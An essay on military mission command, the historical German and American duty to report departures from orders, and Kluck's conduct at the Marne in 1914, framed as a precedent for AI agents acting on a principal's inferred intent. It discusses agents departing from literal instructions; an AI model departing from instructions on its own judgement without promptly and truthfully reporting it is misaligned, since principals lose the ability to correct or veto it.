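# Mission command and the duty to report departures from orders, as a precedent for AI agents

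## What mission command is and why it needs reports

Mission command is a way of leading armed forces in which a superior states the purpose and intended result of an operation and leaves the method to the subordinate. The subordinate may even drop the ordered task once it no longer serves that purpose, but then has a duty to tell the superior. The British Army bases its whole approach to command on this idea, as the programme of the Centre for Army Leadership's *Leadership and Mission Command Conference* (2024) sets out, and the American army, marines and air force each teach a version of it. All of these versions descend from a nineteenth-century German practice. Former German generals coined its German name, Auftragstaktik (roughly "mission tactics"), only after the Second World War, as the American officer John Nelsen explained in *Auftragstaktik* (1987).

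### The terms

An order is any instruction from a superior to a subordinate, whether spoken, written or signalled. For example, a captain might order a sergeant to bring two trucks to the railway station by six o'clock.

A mission order emphasizes the result to be achieved and leaves the means to the subordinate. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) treats it as a technique for writing orders and gives a letter from the American Civil War as a model. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman, his subordinate in the Union army, to break up the Confederate army opposite him and push as far as he could into enemy country, destroying what the enemy needed for the war. Grant expressly declined to set a plan of campaign, but he asked Sherman to send him one as early as possible. Sherman's reply is dated six days later.

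The commander's intent is the superior's statement of an operation's purpose and of the situation it should end in. The US Army wants commanders to write it themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it when the plan no longer works. It can be even shorter. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the American east coast with seven helicopters during the attacks of 11 September 2001. For a week he and his crews worked from three words, "go help Americans", and flew medical and rescue teams to New York and the Pentagon without asking for more instructions.

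Disciplined initiative means acting without an order, or against one that no longer fits, within the commander's intent. The US Army requires it of subordinates. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from the zones where they were to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Many did not wait to regroup, and set out in small parties to cut communication lines, block roads and attack nearby German and Italian positions. According to the US Army, the attacks came in so many places that the defenders badly overestimated the size of the force, by a factor of ten in the worst reports.

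The opposite of mission command is detailed command. The US Marine Corps' *Command and Control* describes a commander who keeps close control, writes explicit orders and expects strict obedience, while information flows up the chain and instructions flow down. American bomber crews over Hanoi in 1972 flew under this system. Their headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the raids, down to the angle at which a B-52 should bank after releasing its bombs, and sent successive attacks in from the same direction at the same altitude. The crews knew that this pattern was causing losses, but headquarters would not take their advice, and 24 bombers were lost or damaged. The US Air Force thinks more freedom might have saved some of them. It still controls nuclear weapons just as rigidly and wants no improvisation in their use.

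Hardly any commander relies purely on "prescriptive command" or purely on mission command. Australian doctrine now places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

### Divided knowledge

Armies delegate because no single person knows enough to make every decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of decisions. The subordinate on the spot sees the local situation first, and passing that knowledge upward takes time and loses some of it. The US Marine Corps gives several reasons for the loss. People notice more than they can put into a message, especially in a crisis. Each headquarters that relays the message delays it and alters it a little. A commander who reads a second-hand account also usually loses the sense of how sure the original observer was, and this is more likely when a screen displays the information impressively. Sometimes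 no message gets through because equipment fails or the enemy interferes with it. The British Army's *Land Operations*, a doctrine manual since withdrawn, expected officers to be ready for this.

These are reasons to let the subordinate decide, but the subordinate also lacks information. A captain may know how deep a river is but not where the artillery is aiming, which road the fuel trucks will take or what the neighbouring unit has orders to do at noon. The superior knows these things, or should. The US Marine Corps calls this grasp of the whole "topsight", and warns that commanders who have only the close-up view risk losing it. Because each knows things the other doesn't, the person who can see the ground should often make the decision, and should tell the superior about any decision that affects the rest of the force. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage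 Through AI-Driven Data Management*, make unequal information a pillar of mission command, with subordinates sending plentiful detail up and superiors sending short statements of intent down.

Better technology shortens the delay, but it doesn't make delegation unnecessary. A general with a better view of the battlefield still has limited attention, and a subordinate whose superior makes the small decisions soon stops making them. Nelsen quotes a general's description of American company commanders in Vietnam who, in the middle of a fight, could look up and see their battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead in helicopters, one above the other, all with advice to give. Matei and Reed fear that displays that use AI to show senior officers the whole battlefield could tempt them to intervene in a similar way.

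### A company at a bridge

In an invented example, a brigade of 4,000 soldiers has to cross a river. Its commander orders a company of 120 to hold the only road bridge from five in the morning until the brigade has crossed. (In a real army, a battalion headquarters would stand between the two, which would add a step to every message but change little else.) His stated intent is to have the brigade and its tanks on the north bank by noon, so that it can block the road the enemy would use to retreat. Situations like this are common in military teaching. A training problem in the Marine Corps Association's *The Commander's Intent* is also about a bridge that a larger force needs for its move north.

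The captain reaches the river at half past four and finds the middle span of the bridge lying in the water. Two kilometres upstream, her scouts find a knee-deep ford with a gravel bed and a farm track leading to it.

If she follows the order literally, she will spend the morning guarding a ruined bridge. The US Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* divides every mission into a task and an intent, and ranks the intent higher because events can make the task obsolete while the intent still holds. Here the task was to hold the bridge, and the intent was to get the brigade across. She therefore leaves eight soldiers at the bridge to stop traffic and takes the rest of the company to secure both banks of the ford. Before setting off, she radios the brigade: "Bridge down, centre span gone. Ford two kilometres upstream, knee-deep, gravel, not tested for tanks. Moving there now, both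 banks held by half past five. Eight soldiers staying at the bridge. Will carry on unless you stop me."

The most valuable part of the message may be the captain's admission of not knowing whether the ford will bear tanks. The intent requires tanks on the north bank, and the brigade has engineers who can check the ford.

The captain's message matters more in a river crossing. The US Army lists river crossings among the operations that may call for tighter control than usual, since many units must act in close sequence within a short time. It also asks subordinates to weigh two things before they use their initiative: whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The captain can judge the first from where she is, but she can only guess at the second, because the timetable she might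 upset is kept at another headquarters.

### What the report is for

Her message first lets the brigade commander adjust what everyone else is doing. He can turn the columns off the main road before they jam it, send engineers to the ford, and tell the artillery that the figures now moving upstream are his own troops. The US Army gives the same reason for reporting, saying that a commander who hears what a subordinate intends can work out how it affects the whole force and start supporting actions.

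He can also say no, perhaps because a neighbouring unit mined the farm track during the night, or because the engineers have a portable bridge that will span the gap by eight o'clock and he wants the company back where it was. The US Air Force points out that a subordinate may accept a risk whose wider consequences nobody can see from that level. When the captain ends by saying she will carry on unless stopped, she is following a procedure called command by negation, in which the subordinate announces an action and carries it out unless the superior forbids it. This lets her act without waiting for permission while he keeps his veto. The British Army wanted superiors to use that veto sparingly, only when a subordinate's decision was unsuitable.

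Superiors also need reports to judge decisions afterwards. Under mission command, a superior delegates authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it, so he has to be able to find out what they did and why. The British Army defines accountability as the requirement and expectation to justify one's actions and decisions. In the German practice that Nelsen describes, an officer who changed or abandoned a task without prior approval, because he could not get it, took full responsibility and had to justify the decision afterwards. A message sent at the time is good evidence for judging such a decision. It records what the captain knew at half past four, before anyone knew the outcome. It also shows the commander how she makes decisions, so he can better judge how much to leave to her in the next operation.

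Some of these uses need a faster report than others. A veto only works before the company has done something it cannot undo, and the chance to redirect other units falls with every minute of delay. A judgement can wait for days. If the captain's radio is dead, she should still go to the ford, because the US Army tells subordinates who cannot reach their commander to act within the commander's intent, but she should also send a runner. Even if the report arrives at seven, too late to stop her, it can still save the tanks a wasted journey.

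Now suppose she makes the same move but tells nobody. The leading tanks drive to the broken bridge and queue in daylight on an open road. The artillery has no friendly troops marked at the ford and may well fire on the people it sees there. The brigade commander tells his superior that the crossing is secure, and the division plans its afternoon on that basis. The operation may fail even though her decision was sound. The British general J. F. C. Fuller, whom the US Army quotes, warned that when front and rear lose touch there will be two battles, "a mythical headquarters battle and an actual front-line one".

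Officers nevertheless have a motive for silence, because a report that helps a superior judge them fairly also helps him punish them. A War College scholar quoted by Breaking Defense, a defence news site, asked whether the army was willing to stand behind an officer who uses disciplined initiative while cut off and ends up with heavy casualties or a friendly-fire incident. The scholar admitted that "we tend to punish people" and that second-guessing from an office is easy. More reporting is not always better, either. The US Air Force observes that staffs who don't trust their subordinates tend to add reports and controls to try to follow everything, which brings back detailed command. The duty to report departures from orders applies only when what the subordinate is doing no longer matches what the superior believes.

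### Departure, refusal and disobedience

General Mark Milley, then the head of the US Army, called the captain's kind of decision "disciplined disobedience" in the Army's *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says*, meaning that the subordinate disobeys a specified task to accomplish its purpose. The phrase invites confusion with other kinds of disobedience, so War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* separates orders that would harm the mission from orders that are immoral and from orders that an officer thinks are bad for the country. Under mission command, a departure from orders serves the superior's purpose by other means. A captain who refuses an unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, rejects the purpose along with the task and answers to the law for doing so. A captain who goes to the ford because it is safer for her, or because she has her own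 views on how the war should end, is simply disobeying, even if the crossing succeeds.

The first and last of these can look identical from the outside, because the same company is at the same ford in both cases. A truthful report with reasons the superior can check is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

### The same problem for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, using software tools or machines. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and often has to rely on inferred intent, which is what it concludes the principal wants beyond the words of the instruction. The agent and the principal also know different things. An agent told to book the nine o'clock train can discover that it is cancelled and that a coach leaves at half past, while the principal knows who is waiting at the other end and whether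 half an hour matters.

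## The duty to report in German and American doctrine

By 1906 at the latest, the German army's written regulations required officers to report departures from orders. Under that year's infantry drill regulations, an officer who saw that events had made an order outdated had to change it or not carry it out, and report this to his superior. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) translates the passage along with the matching parts of earlier and later regulations. Sonnenberger, then a German lieutenant colonel at the US Army's staff college, wanted to know how an officer could tell in advance whether a departure would count as initiative or disobedience.

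### The German regulations, 1869 to 1933

The freedom to act is older than the 1906 text. Prussia began to loosen its control of soldiers in battle after Napoleon beat its army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. The infantry regulations of 1812 described skirmishers, who fought outside the closed ranks, as mostly on their own and needing judgement and cunning. But the next regulations, in 1847, were almost twice as long and returned to more mechanical formations.

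Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian General Staff since 1857, set out the principle for senior commanders in the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. Junior staff officers drafted the text, and Moltke heavily rewrote parts of it, including the chapter on command. He wanted commanders to order only what was absolutely necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding the detail it needed. Officers would often be without orders and would then have to act on their own understanding of their superior's intent.

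The drill regulations of 1888 extended this freedom to small units. A battalion commander now led the battle by giving each company a mission, and stepped in only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the fight in a direction he did not intend. In the foreword, King Wilhelm II threatened to retire officers who restricted their subordinates' freedom. Anyone who broke the parade rules faced punishment, but an officer who misread the part about battle was only to be instructed. Nelsen traces the change to the wars of 1866 and 1870–71, when deadlier weapons forced troops to spread out. Captains and lieutenants had to make decisions they had no training for, often with disastrous results.

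The passages that Sonnenberger translates from the 1869 and 1888 regulations do not include a duty to report a departure from orders. The duty may appear elsewhere in the regulations, or the drafters may have thought it too obvious to write down.

The duty is explicit in the 1906 text. When an order was wrong from the start because the superior "could not sufficiently oversee the circumstances", or when later events had made it obsolete, the subordinate was obliged not to obey it, or to change how he carried it out, and to report this. He kept full responsibility for the choice. The regulations condemned officers who made arbitrary decisions or acted like know-alls instead of obeying, but they also ranked inaction as worse than a wrong choice of means.

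A subordinate can report a departure only if he recognises that one is needed, and for that he must know the purpose of his order. Clemens Spohn gave an example in a German military journal in 1907, available in English in Tactical Notebook's *Learning the Art of Command*. A colonel finds his regiment outnumbered and wants to use his reserve battalion to break off the fight. If he orders the battalion to enable the regiment to break contact, its commander can strike back, threaten a flank or do anything else that works. If the colonel instead orders an attack on the enemy's right flank, the battalion has to keep attacking even after the enemy has stopped attacking, and the regiment can no longer get away. The battalion commander has nothing to report, because as far as he knows the order still makes sense.

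Germany's next general manual, *Command and Combat of the Combined Arms*, appeared in 1921, after the Treaty of Versailles had cut the army to 100,000 men. It drew on a broad study of the war that Hans von Seeckt, who ran the successor to the banned General Staff, had ordered while memories were fresh. The drafters kept the 1906 sentences on responsibility and inaction word for word. A leader who altered a mission or did not carry it out still bore full responsibility, and always had to act "within the framework of the whole". Sonnenberger's quotation of the passage, which leaves out some sentences, does not mention a report. The manual dropped the old warning against arbitrary decisions. Sonnenberger reads this as a sign that officers had abused their freedom less in the First World War than in 1870, perhaps because communications were better or the officers more professional.

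The 1933 manual, *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), brought both back. Its rule on reporting reads, "Whoever changes a mission or does not accomplish it has to report this". The officer also takes sole responsibility for the results. Unlike the 1906 version, the rule covers failure as well as choice. A lieutenant who could not take a hill has the same duty to report as one who decided to take a different hill, so neither gains anything by misrepresenting which happened.

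The Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), an American wartime guide to the enemy's methods, described a stricter condition. A German officer could change his mission "then and then only" when unavoidable or unpredictable events had made it impossible. He had to choose a substitute that helped the general plan and notify the next higher commander at once. The captain in the invented river crossing could still have guarded the ruined bridge, so her order was obsolete but not impossible. She would have had to stay there under the American guide's rule, read literally, but go to the ford under the 1906 rule. The guide is a second-hand summary, however, and the 1933 text is better evidence of what German officers had to do.

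### Did radio create the duty?

Sonnenberger suggests that the 1933 rule reflects better means of control, particularly radio, which the German army had recognised early as a key to mobile warfare. This seems plausible at first, because a tank commander with a radio can report a change of plan in seconds, while his superior still has time to respond.

The 1906 regulations count heavily against it, because they contained the same duty years before ordinary units carried radios. Sonnenberger correctly marks the 1933 clause as an addition to the 1921 manual, but the 1933 drafters were also restoring older material. By his account, their paragraph on leadership follows the 1906 text almost word for word and restores its warning against arbitrary decisions, which was missing in 1921. The drafters probably took the reporting clause from the 1906 text too.

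Prussian commanders were also sending such reports long before radio. On the evening of 2 July 1866, during the war with Austria, patrols of the Prussian First Army found what looked like a large part of the Austrian army near Königgrätz. First Army's commander decided to move his divisions into attack positions early the next morning. At half past nine he sent a messenger to the neighbouring Second Army to explain his plan and ask for help, and soon afterwards he sent an aide with the news to the king and Moltke at royal headquarters. Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that First Army would fail if it attacked alone. He had First Army pin the Austrians from the front while Second Army struck their right flank. The king's aide reached First Army with this decision at four in the morning, about six and a half hours after the first messenger had left, and the Prussians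 went on to win the battle.

First Army's commander was announcing his own plan and may not have been departing from any order. But his message reached someone who knew more about the whole force in time for that person to change the plan, as a report of a departure should.

Radio should also have reduced the number of departures an officer could make alone. In the German practice that Nelsen describes, an officer needed prior approval to abandon a task if he could get it, and radio made approval available far more often. But the 1933 clause does not require anyone to ask first. At most, radio may explain why its drafters thought a duty from the days of messengers was worth restating.

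### Would the commander have given the same mission?

The Bundeswehr, Germany's modern armed forces, has kept the duty to report and added a test for when a departure is justified. Sonnenberger explains the test by sorting initiative into three categories, according to how far the subordinate departs from what the superior asked for.

The mildest form is freedom to choose the method. A captain ordered to hold a bridge decides for herself whether to put her machine guns on the north or south bank. She needs no special justification, because she is still carrying out the order.

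A subordinate may also depart from the mission while staying within the superior's intent, as the captain does when she leaves the bridge for the ford. This requires a fundamental change of situation, meaning that the conditions on which the mission rested no longer exist. Sonnenberger has the subordinate ask whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how the situation would develop. The subordinate must also need to act quickly and be unable to obtain or wait for the superior's decision. She has to report the departure as soon as possible and answer for it.

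In rare cases a subordinate may go beyond the superior's intent. Sonnenberger gives two grounds. The first is an opportunity greater than any the superior imagined when framing the intent. The second is that following the intent would only add losses out of proportion to what it contributed, or would leave the unit unable to fight. The second ground is not in German doctrine, and Sonnenberger presents it as a logical extension of the fundamental-change test. In both cases, the subordinate must still need to act quickly and be unable to contact the superior. Heinz Guderian's advance in 1940 and Hans von Sponeck's retreat in 1941 both raise these questions. The scheme does not cover orders to commit a crime, because German law obliges soldiers to disobey them.

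The captain may depart from her orders only if both conditions hold, as a few variations on the bridge example show. If the span is down but the brigade is not due for three hours and the radio works, the situation has changed fundamentally, but the captain has time to ask and must do so. If the span is down, the radio is dead and the first tanks are on their way, she may go to the ford. If the bridge is intact, the radio is dead and enemy shells are falling around it, the matter is urgent but the situation has not changed fundamentally. Her commander presumably expected the enemy to shell a bridge he wanted to use and would have given the same order, so she stays.

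The earlier version, in which she radios her plan and moves off unless someone stops her, is harder to judge under the German test. The bridge is gone and the brigade needs a crossing soon. But if the brigade commander could have answered within two minutes, a strict reader of the test would say she was able to obtain a decision and should have waited. The argument for letting her go is that the first two minutes of a march are easy to reverse.

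The test also has a weakness that rewording can't fix. The subordinate has to judge what another person would think, using only her own information. The captain can imagine a commander who knows that the bridge is down, but not one who also knows that the engineers will have a portable bridge ready by eight, because she doesn't know that herself. So she may apply the test honestly and still get it wrong, and her report exposes the mistake. The word "fundamental" gives some protection, since it rules out departures based only on a slightly better idea.

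Sonnenberger hoped to find standards that an officer could apply before acting, because history seemed to judge departures from orders by their results. He ended up doubtful, concluding from the cases after Moltke's time that the only lasting rule for a commander acting alone was that success justifies everything. An officer can use the test to guide her own decision, but her superiors may not apply it when they judge her afterwards.

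American doctrine once had a related idea. A 2011 US Army field manual, which Sonnenberger cites, told staffs and subordinate commanders to look for "exceptional information", meaning facts that the commander would have asked for if he had foreseen the need. A broken bridge would be one example. The concept had no formal link to initiative, and the army dropped it in 2012.

### The American sequence

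American regulations have long followed German ones. Under the Prussian field service regulations of 1900, as Spohn summarised them, an order had to contain everything the subordinate needed to act independently and nothing more. If the situation might change before the order arrived, the superior was to avoid detail, state the aim and leave the means open. The American regulations of 1905, which the US Army reprints in its current manual, give almost the same instructions. The manual also opens its passage on initiative with a sentence from 1941 that ranks inaction as a worse fault than an error of judgement, which German officers had read in nearly the same form in 1906.

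The current manual, ADP 6-0 of 2019, gives its rules on departing from orders and reporting in several paragraphs (1-59 to 1-64, and 1-72). The rules form a sequence based on how much time the subordinate has.

1. If time permits, the subordinate tries to reach the commander, describes the new situation and recommends a course of action.
2. "To the greatest extent possible", subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it, unless the commander specifically denies permission.
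3. If the subordinate cannot reach the commander, or has only a short time to seize a passing opportunity, he or she must depart from the order, and reports when able to do so.

The US Army applies the second step to everyday work as well as to emergencies. It wants subordinates to learn to act within the commander's intent before a crisis or a radio failure. An officer who announces small decisions every week gets used to making them, and the commander gets used to that officer's judgement, so both can rely on this experience when the radio fails.

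The third step is an obligation, and it applies in more situations than the German rule. A "golden opportunity" that offers a better chance of success than the original plan is reason enough, even if the original plan would still work. Under the Bundeswehr test, such an opportunity would justify abandoning the mission only if it amounted to a fundamental change.

The two armies also differ over what the subordinate has to report. The German texts of 1906 and 1933 require the officer to report the departure itself, that he altered the order or did not carry it out. Paragraph 1-59 of the American manual requires a report of "the new situation". A single message will usually cover both, but the captain could report that the bridge was down and leave out that she had taken most of her company two kilometres upstream. She would have met the American wording while leaving her commander with a false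 picture of where his troops were. The second step closes this gap when she can reach her commander, because she then has to announce what she means to do, but the gap remains when she acts first and reports later.

### Command by negation

Sailors use the term "command by negation" when a subordinate announces an action and goes ahead unless the commander forbids it. The commander of a US Navy carrier group assigns defence against aircraft, submarines and surface ships to separate officers, who act without asking and keep the commander informed. A ship may have a few minutes' warning of a missile or less, which is too little time to ask permission and get an answer.

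The naval message form UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed", puts the same arrangement into writing. The sender states what he or she will do and when, and goes ahead if no contrary order arrives. Suppose the captain of a destroyer that is running low on fuel signals at 1000, "UNODIR will leave station at 1400 to refuel, returning 1900." The admiral doesn't have to answer, but if he or she expects an air raid at 1500, a one-line refusal will keep the destroyer on station.

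An officer who sends a UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") message can treat silence as consent. If the officer had to ask permission instead, silence would mean no, and a busy admiral could hold up a whole squadron by not reading the messages. But a broken aerial or an unread message also produces silence, and the sender cannot tell these apart from consent. Acknowledging receipt, without giving approval, would remove most of the doubt and take little effort.

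The veto also works only if the sender leaves enough time for it. Before the first irreversible step, the message has to reach the superior, the superior has to think, and the reply has to come back. At Königgrätz this took more than six hours, and the arrangement worked because First Army's commander sent his messengers the night before. By radio the same exchange may take five minutes. An officer who wants to avoid a refusal can still announce a move one minute before making it, which formally complies with the rule but leaves the superior no time to object.

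### When in doubt, act

Under paragraph 1-64, subordinates who are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a passing opportunity should act if they can do so within the commander's intent.

The battle of Königgrätz also illustrates the reason for this instruction. On its way to First Army, the decision from royal headquarters passed through the command post of General von Bonin, a corps commander. It permitted him to advance before his direct superior's orders arrived, but he preferred to wait. Those orders came between 7:15 and 7:45, and his leading troops did not start until 9:30, after the battle had begun. Most officers under pressure probably err as Bonin did, because waiting for orders feels safe and is easy to defend afterwards. An army that wants initiative therefore has reason to favor acting over waiting.

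The argument against this instruction is that an officer in doubt often doesn't know how the action would affect the timing of the wider operation, and can find out by calling headquarters. The instruction therefore works best where units act fairly independently and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with the paratroopers scattered across Sicily. Unless the radio is dead, it is poor advice in a river crossing, where a wrong turn by one company can block a brigade.

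This rule is narrower than the slogan "when in doubt, act" because it covers only doubt about whether to call first. An officer who is unsure what the commander wants cannot be confident of staying within the intent, and so cannot rely on the rule. The officer must also still report afterwards. Even so, the rule is more permissive than the German test, which required an officer to get an answer first if one could be had in time.

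The army's support for those who follow this advice is also a little uneven. Commanders are to accept the consequences of good-faith mistakes "in training". For combat, the manual relies on the trust built in training and on subordinates' confidence that their commander will back them.

General Milley's 2017 phrase "disciplined disobedience" belongs to this more permissive side of American thinking. The army's 2012 and 2019 manuals use the milder "disciplined initiative". Milley's phrase makes it clearer that the order is disobeyed, but it doesn't include the duty to report.

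The 2019 manual replaced two publications from 2012. Under the older text, commanders could deviate only from orders that were unlawful, that risked soldiers' lives or that no longer fitted the situation. The 2019 text still appears to be in force. Matei and Reed treated it as current doctrine in December 2025. In March 2026, the *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table*, an unofficial draft from the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), still listed it under its 2019 date.

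### Rules and practice

German practice may have been much patchier than the written doctrine, and Auftragstaktik may be a flattering name that later writers gave it. Nelsen, who admired the German system, partly concedes this, calling the term an "artificial, after-the-fact construct" that nobody has ever defined precisely. Sonnenberger has found the word in a commentary on the 1906 regulations by Hugo von Freytag-Loringhoven, a General Staff historian, so it is older than Nelsen's account suggests, but one early use does not show that the doctrine was settled. Subordinates' freedom to act also varied over time. During the First World War, trained officers died in large numbers, undertrained reserve officers replaced them, and commanders in the trenches issued increasingly detailed orders. Initiative recovered from 1916, when new defensive tactics, and later new methods of assault, made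 the army depend on small groups again.

German officers noticed the gap at the time. In an earlier part of his 1907 article, which Tactical Notebook also translated, Spohn quoted the rule in the new regulations that higher commanders should order no more than they must and leave the choice of means to subordinates. He suspected that many commanders overstepped this limit because they distrusted their subordinates or wanted to see an order carried out exactly as they had imagined it. The 1933 manual contains a new sentence requiring leaders to allow their subordinates freedom of action. Sonnenberger infers that orders had become too long and too detailed over the previous twelve years of training. This seems right, since drafters usually add such a rule to correct an existing practice.

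The famous examples are not a fair sample either, because the General Staff chose many of them to encourage initiative. In February 1864, during the war with Denmark, Prince Friedrich Karl's corps had orders to secure a narrow neck of land in Schleswig. It got there by nine in the morning, and the prince pressed on to attack the fortified river crossing at Missunde a day early. The attack failed, with fewer than 200 casualties. Moltke had written beforehand that a crossing there would be very difficult. The staff's published account nevertheless praised the prince's independent decision and enterprising spirit. Officers who learned from such cases would have overestimated how well departures from orders usually turn out. Writing about later wars, Sonnenberger similarly wonders how many misjudgements have gone unrecorded for each celebrated success.

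These objections are strong against any claim that German officers generally used their freedom well, but they do much less to undermine the rule itself. The regulations of 1906 and 1933 both include the duty to report, and American intelligence officers recorded a version of it in 1942, when they had no reason to flatter the German army. One would expect officers to follow the rule unevenly, because it required them to put their own disobedience on record.

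A case from 1870 suggests that the General Staff took the duty to report seriously even when it forgave almost everything else. At the start of the war with France, General Karl von Steinmetz was to swing his First Army round the French flank. Instead he marched straight at the French, across roads reserved for the neighbouring army, and ruined Moltke's plan to encircle them near the border. The official account contains no judgement of this. Its only obvious criticism of Steinmetz is that he later tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. By August 1914 the duty to report was in print. That month Alexander von Kluck, who also commanded a German First Army, departed from a directive on the march towards Paris.

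## The Marne, 1914: an army commander departs from a directive and headquarters loses track

Steinmetz's march across Second Army's roads in August 1870 brought on a battle that Moltke had not planned. Moltke meant to cross the river Saar on a broad front on 9 August, but by the 6th First Army was already fighting the French at Spicheren, south of the river. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes this to Steinmetz's wish for the glory of attacking first. He may also have had a grievance, as a biographical article, *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*, says he took an order to clear the roads for Second Army's commander, Prince Friedrich Karl, as an attempt to keep a humbler officer out of the fighting. His columns cut Second Army's forward units off from its main body, and the Prussians won the battle but lost two men for every French casualty, as Sonnenberger recounts.

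Moltke responded by taking back part of the freedom he had given his army commanders. Instead of general directives, he now sent First and Second Armies direct orders, and only royal headquarters could assign or change a road. He was close enough to enforce this, and on 17 August the king moved to the battlefield with his entire staff. Steinmetz had meanwhile hidden his headquarters. Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* records that Moltke eventually relieved him for insubordination outside the fortress of Metz.

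### 30 August to 4 September 1914

In 1914 Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, directed seven German armies in the west from supreme headquarters in Luxembourg. The armies on the right were to swing through Belgium and northern France and drive the French back against the Swiss border. Kluck's First Army marched on the outside of the swing, with General Karl von Bülow's Second Army beside it to the east. Moltke put Kluck under Bülow's control for much of August. Kluck resented this and repeatedly asked Moltke to end it.

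Kluck departed from his instructions twice within a week, and he reported the first departure promptly. His orders were to march south-west towards the lower Seine, which would have taken him west of Paris. On 30 August Bülow, who thought he had just beaten the French Fifth Army decisively, radioed to ask Kluck's First Army to turn inwards and help finish it off. Kluck agreed and that evening told headquarters, which approved. First Army was now heading south-east, to pass east of Paris.

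According to Sonnenberger, headquarters received no reports from First or Second Army on 1 and 2 September. Moltke nevertheless changed the plan on the evening of the 2nd, and his directive reached First Army by wireless during the night. He ordered the armies to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. First Army was to "follow in echelon behind the Second Army", meaning behind and to one side, and protect the flank of the whole advance against an attack from Paris.

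But First Army was about a day's march ahead of Second Army. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2*, from a series of essays on German command in 1914, points out that to fall in behind, First Army would have had to stand still for two days, one for Second Army to catch up and another for it to get in front. Moltke had heard nothing for two days and probably did not know this.

Kluck left a single weak corps, the IV Reserve Corps, to watch Paris and continued south-east with the rest of his army. On 3 September his IX Corps crossed the Marne directly in front of one of Bülow's corps, and late that night Kluck announced that he would carry on towards the town of Montmirail. Bülow was livid, according to Herwig (2020) in *The Marne, 1914*. He had been looking forward to enveloping the French Fifth Army himself, and now had to halt or collide with Kluck's army.

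Kluck reported his departure from the directive to headquarters by wireless on the morning of 4 September. He first asked how the other armies were doing, complained that their reports of decisive victories tended to be followed by appeals for help, and praised the IX Corps. He then said that the directive "could not be carried out under the circumstances", because only First Army was far enough forward to push the French away from Paris. He ended by asking for reinforcements and continuous news. The message, as he later printed it, did not give the positions of his corps or their next destination.

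This was the first that Moltke knew of the departure, and he did not reply, according to *September 4th, 1914* (2014), part of a day-by-day history of the war. In its routine report that evening, First Army included what it had left out of the morning message, that it was advancing towards Coulommiers and Montmirail and would continue the next day. According to *Timeline*, a chronology of German command failures in the campaign, it was this report that showed how far First Army had strayed from the directive.

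So headquarters did not learn that First Army had not followed the directive until more than 24 hours after Kluck received it, and probably did not understand where the army was until the second evening. The French knew sooner, because Allied airmen reported on the afternoon of 3 September that four German corps had turned south-east. General Joseph Galliéni, the military governor of Paris, passed this to the French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, and that night decided to strike First Army's exposed flank if the army stayed on this course.

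### Was the directive out of date?

Kluck defended his decision in his memoirs, excerpted as *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (von Kluck, 1920). His strongest argument is that the directive's purpose, to drive the French south-east and away from Paris, no longer fitted the task it gave First Army, which was to follow behind Second Army. Only First Army could reach the French flank, so spending two days on that task would have defeated the purpose by letting the French escape over the Marne. Kluck could say that he had changed an outdated order and reported the change, as the 1906 regulations then in force required.

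He could also say that he had acted sensibly on what he knew. The reports he had seen suggested the garrison of Paris was no threat, and the supreme command appeared to agree. Nobody had told him that the German armies on the left were stuck in front of France's eastern fortresses. He believed every German army was winning and advancing, in which case the French would have no troops to spare for an attack from Paris.

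But the directive gave Kluck two tasks, and only one of them was out of date. Marching behind Second Army had become impractical, but the flank still needed protection, and more of it as First Army moved past Paris. Kluck writes in his memoirs that he saw the danger of the French moving a mass of troops through Paris, and that the right wing needed another four or five divisions to guard against it. Yet the corps he left behind had 15 infantry battalions instead of the usual 25, no aircraft, and 22,800 men, about 12,000 below strength. Either he was less worried at the time than he later remembered, or he knowingly took the risk against orders.

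Under the modern German test, Kluck's case depends on whether Moltke would still have given him the same mission. By the evening of 4 September, Moltke knew roughly where First Army was, and he ordered it to stay between the rivers Oise and Marne and face Paris. This suggests that the flank was the part of the directive he cared about most, but it doesn't prove what he would have said on the 3rd, because by the 4th he also knew more about French troop movements.

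*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2* goes further and accuses Kluck and his chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, of setting out to deceive headquarters. It argues that rivalry lay behind the decision, since a two-day halt would have put Bülow in front. Rivalry is plausible, but deception is harder to square with a message that openly admitted the directive had not been followed, and Kluck did not hide his movements as Heinz Guderian would in 1940. Kluck can fairly be blamed for the delay, however. The directive had reached him by wireless, so he had a way to reply, though an unreliable one. He marched for a full day before using it to explain himself, whereas the captain at the broken bridge sent her message before she moved off.

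At headquarters, the chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen, called Kluck's conduct disobedience and urged Moltke to consider dismissing him. Moltke refused, citing Auftragstaktik. He had also been lenient in East Prussia that August, when General Hermann von François attacked the Russians at the border against his orders and without telling his army headquarters, which found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. François won the battle and kept his command. Sonnenberger notes that the army in East Prussia was operating alone, while the armies in the west had to coordinate their movements.

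### 5 to 9 September

Moltke's new directive reached First Army at six in the morning on 5 September. The supreme command intended it as an instruction to hold a position, but First Army had moved beyond that position and would have to retreat to comply. Kuhl first suggested driving the French back across the Seine before turning round.

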